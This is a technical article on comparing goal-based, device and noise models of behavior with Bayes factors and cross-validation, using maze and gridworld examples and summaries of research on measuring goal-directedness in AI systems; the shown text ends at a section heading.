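# Marginal likelihood or out-of-sample prediction: how to decide whether a goal explains a system's behavior

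## Two kinds of explanation and two standards for judging them

People explain much of what other people, animals and machines do by naming a goal. A driver leaves the motorway to buy fuel, and a chess program moves its queen to save its rook. The same behavior can usually also be explained without a goal, as random error or as a fixed reaction to whatever came just before. An observer can write each explanation as a statistical model that assigns probabilities to actions, then ask which model the behavior supports. Statisticians have two standards for deciding this. The marginal likelihood is the probability a model assigned to the observed data before it was adjusted to fit them. Held-out prediction measures how well a fitted model forecasts data that weren't used to fit it. The two standards can favor different models of the same behavior, so whether a goal explains what a system did depends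 partly on which standard the observer applies.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns round and starts running the other way. She may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may be moving erratically toward the place she was heading for all along. Each explanation fits her movements so far, but they lead us to expect different things next. If she is running to an errand and finds the street closed, she will look for another way there, but if the turn was a lapse, it served no goal, so we have no reason to expect her to take a detour to keep going in that direction.

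Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build a definition of agency on this difference in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent. Their example of a system that does adapt is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The ice is slippery, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so choosing right yields the cheese 70 percent of the time. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, and the mouse learned of the change, a mouse that wants cheese would choose left.

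A trained policy whose parameters no longer change generally cannot adapt in this way, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent and usually not the finished policy. They treat a thermostat the same way. If its heater started cooling the room instead, the thermostat would behave as before, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Failure to adapt is therefore weaker evidence against a goal than it first looks, unless the system had some way to learn of the change.

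For AI systems, the choice of explanation affects what kind of accident to prepare for. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split the errors into bias (a consistent tendency toward a particular wrong result) and variance (scatter between attempts). They compare failures dominated by bias to pursuit of the wrong goal, and failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents. In the 2025 models they tested, the share of error due to variance grew with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Larger models erred more consistently on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

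Consistent behavior alone does not show that a system has a goal. If a program misreads every date in the same way, its errors are pure bias, but it is not pursuing a goal. Distinguishing goals from errors requires at least three kinds of model and some definitions.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action a system might take, given what it has observed and done so far. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or outcome to represent what the system supposedly wants. A *goal-based model* predicts actions by assuming that the system chooses, with some error rate, whatever best serves a specified reward function. The model's *reward class* is the set of reward functions it allows. A *noise model* treats actions as random and independent of any outcome. A *device model* maps inputs directly to actions, as in "turn right at a wall", without reference to a goal.

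Goal-based and device models of the same system can be very similar. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) note that the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" describes a thermostat about as simply as the goal "keep the room near the setting". They then compare the two kinds of description using Bayes' rule.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates a reward function from observed behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning in its usual form assumes that a reward function exists, so it will return a goal even for a tossed coin. Testing whether a system has a goal at all requires comparison with a model that has none.

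### From the intentional stance to inverse planning

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), a work of philosophy, is the best-known statement of the idea that predictive success justifies attributing goals to a system. It describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work from the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that it will do what its maker built it to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett claims that any system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this last way really does have beliefs and desires. Whether such success shows that a goal is real or merely useful is a separate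 dispute.

The prediction does not have to be exact. Dennett points out that in most chess positions many moves are legal but only a few have any merit, so assuming that the opponent wants to win reduces the number of likely moves even when it cannot identify which one the opponent will play. The agent does not have to be perfectly rational either, since one can start by assuming ideal rationality and revise downward. Both points apply to a goal-based model with an error rate, which spreads its probability unevenly over several actions.

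Dennett also saw how easily a goal can be made to fit behavior. A lectern behaves exactly as a rational agent would if it believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted above all to stay there. This account fits every observation, but Dennett rejects it because it adds no predictive power. We already knew the lectern would stay put, and its beliefs and desires were chosen to match. He makes a related complaint about astrology, whose prophecies are often vague enough that almost any outcome confirms them. A good fit to behavior already observed is therefore poor evidence for a goal when the goal could be chosen to match that behavior.

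Baker and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation, which they call inverse planning. They model a figure in a maze as a planner that knows the layout, pays a small cost for every step until it arrives, and picks each step with a probability that rises with the step's expected value. A parameter β sets how strict this preference is. At high β the figure keeps close to the shortest path, and at low β it wanders. Given a goal, the planner model yields the probability of any sequence of actions, and Bayes' rule then runs the inference backward:

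$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions, environment})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal, environment})\;P(\text{goal}\mid\text{environment})$$

To predict the next actions, one averages the planner's forecasts over all the candidate goals, weighting each goal by the probability it now has.

The explanation for the woman's turn in the street depends on which goals the model allows. If it allows only a single fixed destination, her turn can only be explained as noise. If it allows goals to change along the way, the explanation is that she changed her mind, and if it allows a subgoal, the explanation is that she had a letter to post. Baker and colleagues compared these versions of the model with the judgments of people who watched animated figures move through mazes. When 16 participants rated the likely destination partway along a path, the changing-goal version matched their ratings best,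 with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for the subgoal version and 0.82 for the fixed-goal version. A crude rule that used only the latest step reached 0.96.

The ranking changed when 23 other participants had to predict a figure's route from a new starting point. The subgoal version reached 0.96, and the fixed-goal version fell to about zero. The changing-goal version reached only 0.54, even after the researchers extended it to the task. This was because it was flexible enough to fit each detour as a change of goal, so the detours did little to constrain its predictions and it predicted more arbitrary changes.

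These correlations measure agreement with human observers, who may be wrong about goals. The participants had also been told they were watching intelligent aliens, so neither they nor the models had to decide whether there was a goal at all. But Baker and colleagues did recognize a danger in deciding this, which is that any path fits some sequence of subgoals if the sequence can be as long as one likes. They guarded against it in two ways. Bayesian inference within each model gives complicated goals a lower prior probability, which a better fit has to outweigh. They also compared models by cross-validation, which involves fitting a model to part of the data, scoring it on the rest, and repeating this over different splits.

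### The marginal likelihood and the held-out log score

Those safeguards correspond to the two standards. Write $D$ for the observed data, $M$ for a model and $\theta$ for its adjustable parameters, such as the goal and the error rate. The marginal likelihood, also called the Bayesian evidence, is

$$p(D\mid M)=\int p(D\mid\theta,M)\,p(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta .$$

The marginal likelihood is the probability of all the data averaged over the model's parameter settings, with each setting weighted by its prior probability. This average is calculated with an integral for continuous parameters and a sum for discrete ones, such as a choice among goals. It includes settings that predict the data badly as well as those that predict them well.

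For held-out prediction, one divides the data into a part $D_{\text{fit}}$, from which the model learns its parameters, and a part that it has not seen. The held-out log score is

$$S(M)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unseen}}\ln p(y_i\mid D_{\text{fit}},M),$$

where $y_i$ is one unseen observation. In the Bayesian version, the probability inside the logarithm is again an average over parameter settings, but now with the weights they have after the fitting data, so settings that the fitting data have discredited hardly count. The formula leaves open where the unseen observations come from. They may be further actions in the same surroundings, or they may come from a *held-out environment*, whose layout, dynamics or incentives differ from those in which the model was fitted.

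The score uses a logarithm because the probabilities of successive observations multiply, and logarithms turn products into sums. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A forecast that gave probability 0.9 to what happened scores −0.11 nats, one that gave it 0.5 scores −0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 scores −4.61. Scores closer to zero are better, and confident mistakes lower the score sharply. If one model scores one nat higher than another, it gave the same events a probability about 2.7 times as large.

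The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*, and its logarithm is the difference between their log marginal likelihoods in nats. Kass and Raftery (1995) trace it to work that Harold Jeffreys began publishing in 1935, and describe it as the odds on a hypothesis after the data, when its probability beforehand was one-half. The Bayes factor measures how far the data should move an observer's opinion, but the starting opinion has to come from elsewhere. If an observer starts at even odds, a Bayes factor of 20 in favor of a goal moves them to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent. An observer who starts at 10 to 1 against the goal ends at only 2 to 1 in favor, about 67 percent.

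One common scale treats a Bayes factor below 3 (1.1 nats) as barely worth mentioning, 3 to 20 as positive evidence, 20 to 150 as strong, and above 150 (5 nats) as very strong. Jeffreys used different cutoffs and called a factor above 100 decisive. These labels are conventions, like the 5 percent threshold for p-values, and the factor is more informative than its label.

### A maze with 64 exits

We can illustrate both standards with a small maze in which a system turns left or right at each of 20 junctions. Under the noise model, every turn has probability one-half regardless of where it leads, and there are no parameters to fit.

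The goal-based model assumes that the system is trying to reach one of 64 exits. Its reward class has one reward function for each exit, which gives 1 for reaching that exit and 0 for anything else. The model does not specify which exit is the goal, so each has prior probability 1/64. From any junction, every exit lies either to the left or to the right. The system turns toward its goal with probability θ, which is the same at all 20 junctions, so its error rate is 1 − θ. The model also treats θ as unknown, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1.

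The uniform prior is broad enough to include a system that never errs (θ = 1) and one that turns at random (θ = ½), for which the goal-based model and the coin make identical predictions. It also includes systems that mostly steer away from the exit, which few people would call pursuing it. A modeler might exclude those systems by ruling out values below ½, but the uniform prior keeps the arithmetic short.

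One exit agrees with 15 of the 20 observed turns, meaning that the system turned toward it 15 times and away from it 5 times. For simplicity, each of the other 63 exits agrees with exactly 10. The observer found the best-matching exit by searching all 64 after the turns were known, and with that many candidates, one may agree with 15 turns by luck. Someone who sees only that exit will still be inclined to say that the system was heading there and made a few mistakes.

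## Computing the marginal likelihood of a goal model and a noise model

To judge whether the 15 matching turns support a goal, an observer has to compute the probability each model assigns to the whole sequence of 20 turns. The noise model assigns every such sequence the same probability, (½)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

The goal-based model has two unknowns, the exit and the error rate, and the observer has to average over both. The steps are:

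1. List the goals that the system might have.
2. Give each goal a prior weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Choose an action rule that converts a goal into probabilities of actions and leaves room for error.
4. For each goal, average the probability of the observed actions over all values of the error rate.
5. Average the results over the goals, using the prior weights.
6. Calculate the rival's marginal likelihood in the same way, and divide one by the other to get the Bayes factor.

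In the maze, the first three steps gave 64 equally weighted exits and a probability θ of turning toward the goal. The observer has to finish these steps before looking at the turns. Someone who lists the exits afterward can favor whichever one happened to fit, so the average is no longer the probability the model assigned to the data in advance.

There are many possible action rules. The maze rule treats all errors alike, whereas Baker and colleagues' rule makes an action more probable the higher its value, so worse errors are rarer. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) has separate error terms for the system's goal, its search for a plan and its execution of the plan. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) compared models of how people infer goals. It found that changing the action rule could greatly affect how well a model matched human judgments about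 which goal someone had, while changing the prior weights on the goals had less effect. The prior weights matter a lot, however, when the question is whether there is a goal at all.

Step 4 is easier than it looks. If an exit agrees with $k$ of $n$ turns, the sequence has probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$ for a given θ, and with a uniform prior the average over θ is

$$\int_0^1\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}} .$$

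This is a Beta integral. If every θ is equally likely beforehand, the $n+1$ possible totals of correct turns, from 0 to $n$, are equally likely too, so each has probability $1/(n+1)$. The binomial coefficient counts the orders in which $k$ correct turns can fall among $n$ turns, and the model treats these orders as equally likely.

For the best-matching exit, a total of 15 correct turns has probability 1/21 and can occur in 15,504 orders, so the observed sequence has probability 1 in 325,584. That is 3.22 times its probability under the noise model. For an exit that agrees with 10 turns, the total can occur in 184,756 orders, so the probability falls to 1 in 3,879,876, which is 0.27 times the noise model's.

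Step 5 averages these ratios. With 64 exits, one has a ratio of 3.22 and the other 63 have 0.27, so the Bayes factor is (3.22 + 63 × 0.27)/64, or 0.32. Shorter lists give different answers for the same turns:

| Exits on the list | Bayes factor, goal against noise | Log Bayes factor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, named in advance | 3.22 | +1.17 |
| 4 | 1.01 | +0.01 |
| 64 | 0.32 | −1.15 |

The evidence favors a goal by about 3.2 to 1 if the observer named the exit before the system moved, but it favors random turning by about the same ratio if the observer was considering 64 possible exits.

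### The Occam penalty for an unnamed goal

This is fair to the second observer, even though both observers saw exactly the same behavior. A system that turns at random will agree with any particular exit on 15 or more of 20 turns about 2 percent of the time. If the directions to the 64 exits are unrelated to one another, on average 1.3 exits will match that well by luck, so we should expect to find one. Averaging over the list accounts for this without a separate correction.

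Statisticians call the effect an Occam penalty, after the principle of preferring the simpler of two adequate explanations. In *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, MacKay (2003) represents each model as a curve showing how its probability is spread over all possible data sets. The total is always 1, so a model that spreads its probability over many data sets can assign only a little to each. A goal-based model with 64 exits must assign some probability to journeys to every exit.

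The penalty has two parts in the maze. If the observer picks both the best exit and the best value of θ, which is 0.75, the sequence is 13.7 times as probable under the goal model as under the noise model. Averaging over θ reduces this ratio to 3.22, and averaging over the exits as well reduces it to 0.32. Someone who reported only the best fit would overstate the evidence for a goal by a factor of more than 40.

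The length of the list affects the Bayes factor only through the prior weight on the exit that fits. If that weight is $w$, the Bayes factor is $3.22w+0.27(1-w)$, which exceeds 1 when $w$ is above about 0.25. So these 20 turns favor a goal only if the observer had already given this exit at least that much weight. An observer could have good reason to do so, for instance if the other exits were locked.

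Even with all 64 exits on the list, evidence for a real goal can outweigh the penalty, which never exceeds ln 64, or 4.2 nats, however long the system is watched. If the system keeps turning toward the same exit three times out of four, and the other exits keep matching half the time, the Bayes factor is only 0.69 after 40 turns but 5.7 after 60. Greater accuracy could also outweigh the penalty in fewer turns. If an exit matched 18 of the original 20 turns, the Bayes factor would be 4.4, but with 17 matches it would be only 0.95.

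The observer also knows little about which exit is the goal. Even if they were certain that the system had one of the 64 exits as its goal, the best-matching exit would have a probability of only 16 percent, and the other 63 would share the rest. Those 63 exits also supply 84 percent of the goal-based model's marginal likelihood, because a system that pursues a goal with a high error rate behaves much like a system with no goal. For this reason, adding more exits would never lower the Bayes factor below 0.27.

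### Agents and devices in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues applied the procedure to a triangle on a grid with walls and four colored balloons. An experimenter steers the triangle up, down, left or right, and a program calculates whether its path looks more like pursuit of a balloon or a set of fixed reactions. Here the goal model is compared with a device model, which can learn regularities that a coin-flip model cannot.

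Their goal-based model gives each of the four balloons a prior weight of ¼. For each balloon the program first solves the planning problem, with a reward of 1 for reaching the balloon and 0 elsewhere, to find the best action or actions in every cell. The system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, dividing the probability equally where several actions qualify. Orseau and colleagues put a uniform prior on the error rate ε and average it out with the Beta integral:

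$$P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})=\left(\prod_{\text{best}}\frac{1}{b_t}\right)\left(\prod_{\text{not best}}\frac{1}{4-b_t}\right)\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $T^+$ is the number at which the system took a best action, and $b_t$ is the number of best actions available at step $t$. The first product runs over the steps at which the system took a best action, and the second runs over the remaining steps. In a maze with two-way turns and one correct choice at each, both products equal 1 and the formula reduces to the one for the exits.

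In the device model, the next action depends on a context, which consists of the last action and the kind of cell that lies ahead in that direction. With four possible last actions and six kinds of cell, there are 24 contexts. Each context has its own unknown probabilities for the four actions, again with a uniform prior, so every action in a new context starts with probability ¼. If the first five actions in a context are all the same, that action has probability 6/9 the next time, so a system that always turns right at a wall soon becomes easy to predict.

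Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods, which are log marginal likelihoods with the sign reversed, so lower scores are better. The last column below is the difference between the two scores, and positive values favor a goal.

| Path | Device model | Goal-based model | Log Bayes factor for a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | −19.47 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | +6.85 |
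| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | +11.49 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | −25.46 |
| Changing balloons midway, one fixed goal allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 | −27.66 |
| Changing balloons midway, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | +34.18 |
| Random walk of 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | −2.47 |

Most of these results match what a person would say on seeing the path. Surprisingly, the roundabout route is stronger evidence of a goal than the straight one. It took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but a longer route provides more data, and enough of its steps led toward the balloon to outweigh the detours. A model that chose among four moves with equal probability would score 91.5 on those 66 steps, worse than either model. On the 25 steps of circling, it would score 34.7, better than the goal-based model.

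For the path along the walls, the 25 nats count only against the claim that the triangle was heading for a balloon, because the four balloons were the only goals in the reward class. Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say that the system wants to avoid walls, but they take the device model's simple rule as the better explanation. Testing whether the triangle wanted to avoid walls would require adding a reward function for that goal and running the comparison again.

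The sixth row of the table uses the same path and device model but gives the opposite result, because Orseau and colleagues changed the goal-based model. The triangle heads for one balloon and turns toward another before arriving. If the system can have only one goal throughout, much of that path counts as error, and the device model scores 27.66 nats higher. When they allowed the goal to change, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the goal-based model scored 34.18 nats higher. The closed form did not combine well with switching, so they averaged over 50 fixed error rates instead.

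Allowing switching adds only a small penalty, at most ln(t + 1) nats by step t if no switch occurs. It is still a modeling choice, and Orseau and colleagues used the switching version only for this path, saying that it made little difference on the others. It would be cleaner to include both versions in the goal-based model from the start, with weight ½ each. That could raise the score by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the goal-based model would still win easily here. If there were a dozen variants and the margin were narrower, picking the best variant afterward could determine which model wins.

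The comparison fails differently on the random walk, because neither model describes it well. The device model wins by 2.47 nats, which gives it a probability of 92 percent if the two models have equal prior weights. Orseau and colleagues say that random behavior is hard to explain either way, and both scores are high, but the comparison lacks a noise model. Their counts for this path cover 99 actions, including attempts to move into walls. A noise model that chooses among the four actions with equal probability would score 137.2 on them (138.6 on a full 100), which is 4.4 nats better than the device model and 6.9 better than the goal-based one. If all three models started with equal weight, the noise model would end up with a probability of about 99 percent and the device model with about 1 percent.

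The device model can represent random behavior, since it allows all four actions to be equally likely in every context. Its marginal likelihood is still lower than the coin's. Although the device model has no goal, it too incurs an Occam penalty, because it spreads prior probability over a vast number of patterned reactions that the triangle never showed.

### How the calculation can mislead

A vague prior can give a goal-based model a lower marginal likelihood than a noise model, however well the goal fits. The classic case is Lindley's paradox, which Dennis Lindley described in 1957. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) discusses a test of whether the mean of a normal distribution has a particular value. The average of 16,818 observations lies 1.96 standard errors from that value. A significance test rejects the value at the 5 percent level, but a Bayesian who starts from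 even odds ends up 95 percent confident that it is correct. This happens because the prior under the alternative hypothesis is spread over a wide range of means, and in so large a sample nearly all of them fit far worse than the value being tested.

The same mathematics has another reading that matters more for goals, in which the sample stays small and the prior under the alternative widens. As the prior's width grows without limit, so does the Bayes factor in favor of the simpler hypothesis, whatever the data. Robert doesn't find this paradoxical, since an observer who is completely undecided about what the alternative predicts has no good reason to choose it. That seems right, but it means a wide prior isn't neutral. Kass and Raftery note that the effect of a prior fades with more data when estimating a parameter, but not in the same way when comparing models. They recommend recalculating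 the Bayes factor with other reasonable priors, for example after halving and doubling the prior's spread.

This problem is less severe in the maze because θ must lie between 0 and 1. Baker and colleagues' parameter β, which sets how strongly a system prefers better actions, has no upper limit. Suppose the observer names the exit in advance and assumes that the system turns toward it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. Then β = 0 is equivalent to a coin flip, and the best fit to 15 turns toward the exit out of 20 is about β = 1.1. With a uniform prior on β from 0 to 5, the Bayes factor is 3.6 in favor of the goal. If the upper limit is 50, the factor falls to 0.36, and if it is 500, to 0.036. The factor falls even though the system and the best fit stay the same, because this system made five errors and the wider priors put nearly all their weight on systems that almost never err.

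The list of goals is another kind of prior, and often a more arbitrary one. The maze has exits that one can count, but in most situations it is unclear where one goal ends and the next begins. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of winning a tennis match, winning it within a certain margin, or winning it within a certain time. Whether these count as one goal or three affects the weight on each. The paper concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Orseau and colleagues accept part of this, since they present their probability as relative to the observer's background knowledge and biases.

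To make the list less arbitrary, Orseau and colleagues propose an ideal version of their method that includes every goal a computer program can specify and halves a goal's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. They treat devices the same way. The weights still depend on the programming language. Oddly, this version also limits the evidence for a goal to a fixed amount, however long the system pursues it. A device's program can contain a complete interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most that interpreter's length to the description.

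They consider a prior that also penalizes devices for computing time, which greatly weakens this limit. But the goal-based model incurs no penalty for planning, so now almost everything may look like an agent. As a remedy, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. It is hard to justify doubling over some other adjustment, except that it gives sensible answers.

#### Approximations

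With 64 exits, a computer can calculate the sum exactly. With a reward function that has thousands of adjustable numbers, it can't, so researchers use approximations. Laplace's method finds the best-fitting parameters and treats the peak around them as a normal curve, whose area is easy to calculate. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is cruder. In the form that approximates a log marginal likelihood, it is the log likelihood at the best fit minus half the logarithm of the sample size for each parameter. Kass and Raftery find Laplace's method worrying with fewer than 5 observations per parameter and usually adequate with more than 20. They consider BIC a reasonable rough guide, although the error in a Bayes factor calculated from it does not generally vanish even in very large samples.

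Laplace's method and BIC both do well in the maze when the observer has named the exit. The exact factor is 3.22, Laplace's method gives 3.3 and BIC gives 3.1. With 64 exits, the exact factor is 0.32, but BIC overestimates it and Laplace's method underestimates it. BIC applied to the best exit still gives 3.1, because the formula has no term for picking an item from a list. Laplace's method around the best exit, with its prior weight of 1/64, gives 0.05, because it leaves out the other 63 exits, which supply 84 percent of the marginal likelihood. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) identifies the same weakness in neural networks, where Laplace's method represents only one of many peaks and so misjudges the Occam penalty.

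#### When both models are false

The ratio of two marginal likelihoods can always be computed, even if neither model resembles the system. Orseau and colleagues assume that either their agents or their devices explain any path, "and nothing else", so the probabilities of the two explanations add up to 1 however the triangle moves.

The same thing can happen in the maze. Suppose the system turned right at all 20 junctions, and the exit the observer named in advance happened to lie to the right at 15 of them. The Bayes factor for the goal against the coin is still 3.22. But a device model with a single unknown probability of turning right, again with a uniform prior, gives this sequence a probability of 1/21, which is 15,504 times its probability under the goal-based model. An observer who compared the goal model only with the noise model would have evidence for a goal in a system that simply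 turns right.

A Bayes factor is still meaningful when both models are false. Kass and Raftery point out that a model's log marginal likelihood is also its total log score for predicting each observation from the ones before it. The log Bayes factor is the difference between two such totals, and one model can predict better than another without being true. But the result can no longer be read as the probability that the system has a goal. The practical defense is to compare more models, including at least a coin model and a simple device model.

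### Comparing ways of generating a policy

The calculations so far concern a single sequence of actions. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, apply a closely related ratio to a whole policy, which in their basic setting specifies one action for every state. They ask how likely the policy would be to turn up if someone generated policies in one way or another:

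- *Uniform policy sampling* picks an action at random for every state.
- *Uniform reward sampling* assigns a random reward between −1 and 1 to every transition, then finds a policy that is optimal or nearly so for those rewards.
- *Uniform sparsity sampling* does the same but gives rewards to only some of the transitions, so that a good policy often has to plan further ahead.

The goal-directedness of a policy π is then a ratio such as

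$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{uniform reward sampling})}{P(\pi\mid\text{uniform policy sampling})} .$$

This is a Bayes factor with the policy itself as the data. The numerator is the policy's probability averaged over reward functions, as the goal-based model averages over exits, and the denominator is the policy's probability under a noise model. The environments in the simplest experiment had 10 states and 4 actions, which allows 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, coincidentally the same as the number of possible turn sequences in the maze. The noise model gives each policy the same probability.

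The numerator is harder to compute because nobody can enumerate all the reward functions. Xu and Rivera avoid this problem by generating half their policies by each method and training a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy. If the classifier assigns probability $p$ to reward sampling, Bayes' rule with even prior odds gives a ratio of $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9. The estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the classifier's probabilities, and it can be wrong if the classifier learns some side effect of how the policies were made.

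In the small environments, the classifiers did find a difference. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state indefinitely. Policies optimal for some reward did so less often than random ones, and they tended to pass through states from which more other states were reachable. Xu and Rivera connect this to earlier work on power-seeking, which found that optimal policies often keep many options available. But they had built these environments so that staying in place was always possible. In environments with random transition probabilities, the optimal policies for 10,000 sampled reward functions were spread almost evenly, and none appeared more than three times. Sampling rewards then gives nearly the same distribution over policies as sampling policies directly, so the ratio will be close to 1 for most policies.

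In a larger environment, Xu and Rivera trained policies for a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger, using random rewards that were either sparse or spread over all the states. Their classifiers learned to separate the two groups. They then randomly changed 70 to 80 of the actions in policies trained on the ordinary taxi task, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have made the policies much less goal-directed, but the classifiers rated them about the same. The ratings also stayed the same after another alteration, which changed the taxi's actions but preserved its tendency to stay in place. The classifiers seem to have measured mainly how often a policy stays where it is. Xu and Rivera call these tests inconclusive and count the failed one as evidence against their classifiers.

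They also tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, by fine-tuning copies on mathematics problems with a training signal from one token (a word or piece of a word), ten tokens, or every token in each text. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could correctly order copies trained on a different set of problems by how many tokens had supplied the signal. This method differs considerably from the original ratio because it uses neither a set of reward functions nor a probability for the policy. The result shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects to treating that sparsity as goal-directedness, and the experiment did not test whether the models trained with the sparser signal pursued anything.

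## Scoring the same models by cross-validation

The marginal likelihood scores the predictions a model makes before any fitting. Cross-validation measures how well the model forecasts after learning from some of the behavior, which an observer may care about more. The observer splits the data into folds, predicts each fold after fitting the model to the others, and adds up the log scores of those predictions. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single observation, so 20 observations need 20 fits.

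The result to report is a difference between models, along with a standard error. If $d_i$ is the goal-based model's log score on held-out unit $i$ minus its rival's, then

$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i,\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\Delta)=\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_i-\bar d\right)^2},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference. The standard error estimates how much the total would vary if the observer collected another $n$ units of the same kind. A total within about two standard errors of zero doesn't settle which model predicts better.

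### Choosing what to hold out

The held-out unit can be a single step, a whole trajectory or an individual. Single steps give the most data points, but the steps around them can reveal the answer. Suppose a record lists the places a mouse visited in order, and the observer hides only its choice at the tenth junction. The next entry still shows where the mouse went, so a model that can use the entries on both sides will fill in the choice without assuming that the mouse has a goal.

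Later steps can also reveal the goal. If the mouse reached water five steps after the hidden choice, a goal-based model fitted to those five steps will infer that it was heading for water and use that to predict the hidden choice. Someone making a real forecast would not know where the mouse would end up. Predicting each step only from earlier ones avoids this problem, and the sum of those scores is again the log marginal likelihood.

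Holding out whole trajectories tests whether a model can predict another trip by an individual it already knows. Holding out individuals tests whether what it learned applies to an animal it has never seen. The larger units leave fewer data points, but the standard error is more honest. Ten mice may make 100,000 choices between them, and a formula that treats those choices as independent will give a tiny standard error even if the result depends on the habits of two mice. (Holding out a whole environment is a harder test, which a later section takes up.)

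### Leave-one-out for the maze

In the maze with 64 exits, both models treat the turns as independent given the exit and the error rate, and neither uses the system's later position to fill in a missing turn. Leaving out single turns therefore avoids the first kind of leak, but the result applies only to further turns on the same journey.

If the observer named the best-matching exit in advance, only the probability θ of turning toward it has to be fitted. With a uniform prior, a model that has seen $m$ matches in 19 turns gives the next match a probability of $(m+1)/21$. When the held-out turn is one of the 15 matches, the other 19 turns contain 14 matches, so the model gives it 15/21, or 0.714. When the held-out turn is one of the five misses, the others contain 15 matches and four misses, so the model gives it only 5/21, or 0.238. The noise model always gives ½. The goal-based model therefore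 gains 0.357 nats on each match and loses 0.742 on each miss:

$$\Delta=15\times0.357-5\times0.742=+1.64 .$$

The standard error is 2.18, so this is a lead of less than one standard error.

An observer who didn't name the exit can treat it in two ways. The first is to let each fold choose the exit that best fits its 19 turns. The leading exit matches 14 or 15 of them and every other exit matches 9 or 10, so all 20 folds choose the same exit and the total is +1.64 again. Leave-one-out doesn't correct for the search through 64 exits. If the leading exit's 15 matches were luck, at least 14 of them are still among the 19 turns each fold uses to choose.

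The second way is to average over all 64 exits in each fold, weighting each by how well it explains the 19 remaining turns. When the held-out turn is a match, the leading exit has a weight of 11 percent, and the averaged forecast gives the turn a probability of 0.503. When the held-out turn is a miss, the remaining turns fit the leading exit better, so its weight rises to 27 percent and the forecast gives the turn a probability of 0.411. The model gains 0.006 nats on each match and loses 0.196 on each miss, for a total of −0.90.

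| Treatment of the exit | Leave-one-out difference, goal minus noise (nats) | Standard error | Log Bayes factor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | +1.64 | 2.18 | +1.17 |
| Best exit chosen in each fold | +1.64 | 2.18 | |
| Averaged over all 64 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −1.15 |

The two standards favor the same model here when they treat the exit in the same way. They appear to conflict if one observer reports the leave-one-out score of the best exit (+1.64) and another reports the Bayes factor for the whole list of exits (−1.15), but most of that gap comes from picking one goal instead of averaging over goals. Published comparisons often mix picking and averaging because programs for inverse reinforcement learning usually return one best-fitting reward function.

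Testing the fitted model on new data would reveal a lucky pick. Suppose the system turns at random, and the observer fits the model for the leading exit to all 20 turns and then watches 20 more. The fitted model gives each turn toward that exit a probability of 16/22, but only about half the new turns will go that way, so on average it will score 2.3 nats lower than the noise model on those turns.

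The observer should still choose the exit afresh in each fold, because this matters a great deal when two exits fit about equally well. Suppose a second exit also matched 15 turns but missed a different five. Ten turns would then match only one of the two exits. When one of those ten is held out, the exit it matched has 14 matches left and the other has 15, so the observer chooses the other exit and gives the held-out turn a probability of only 5/21. The total falls to −3.85 nats. An observer who chose one exit beforehand, using all 20 turns, and refitted only θ would still report +1.64 nats.

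The same rule applies to every other choice that depends on the data, such as the number of goals or how much history a device model uses. An observer who compares several settings should do so within the fitting data, with a second round of cross-validation if necessary, and use the held-out fold only once.

### When the noise model is true

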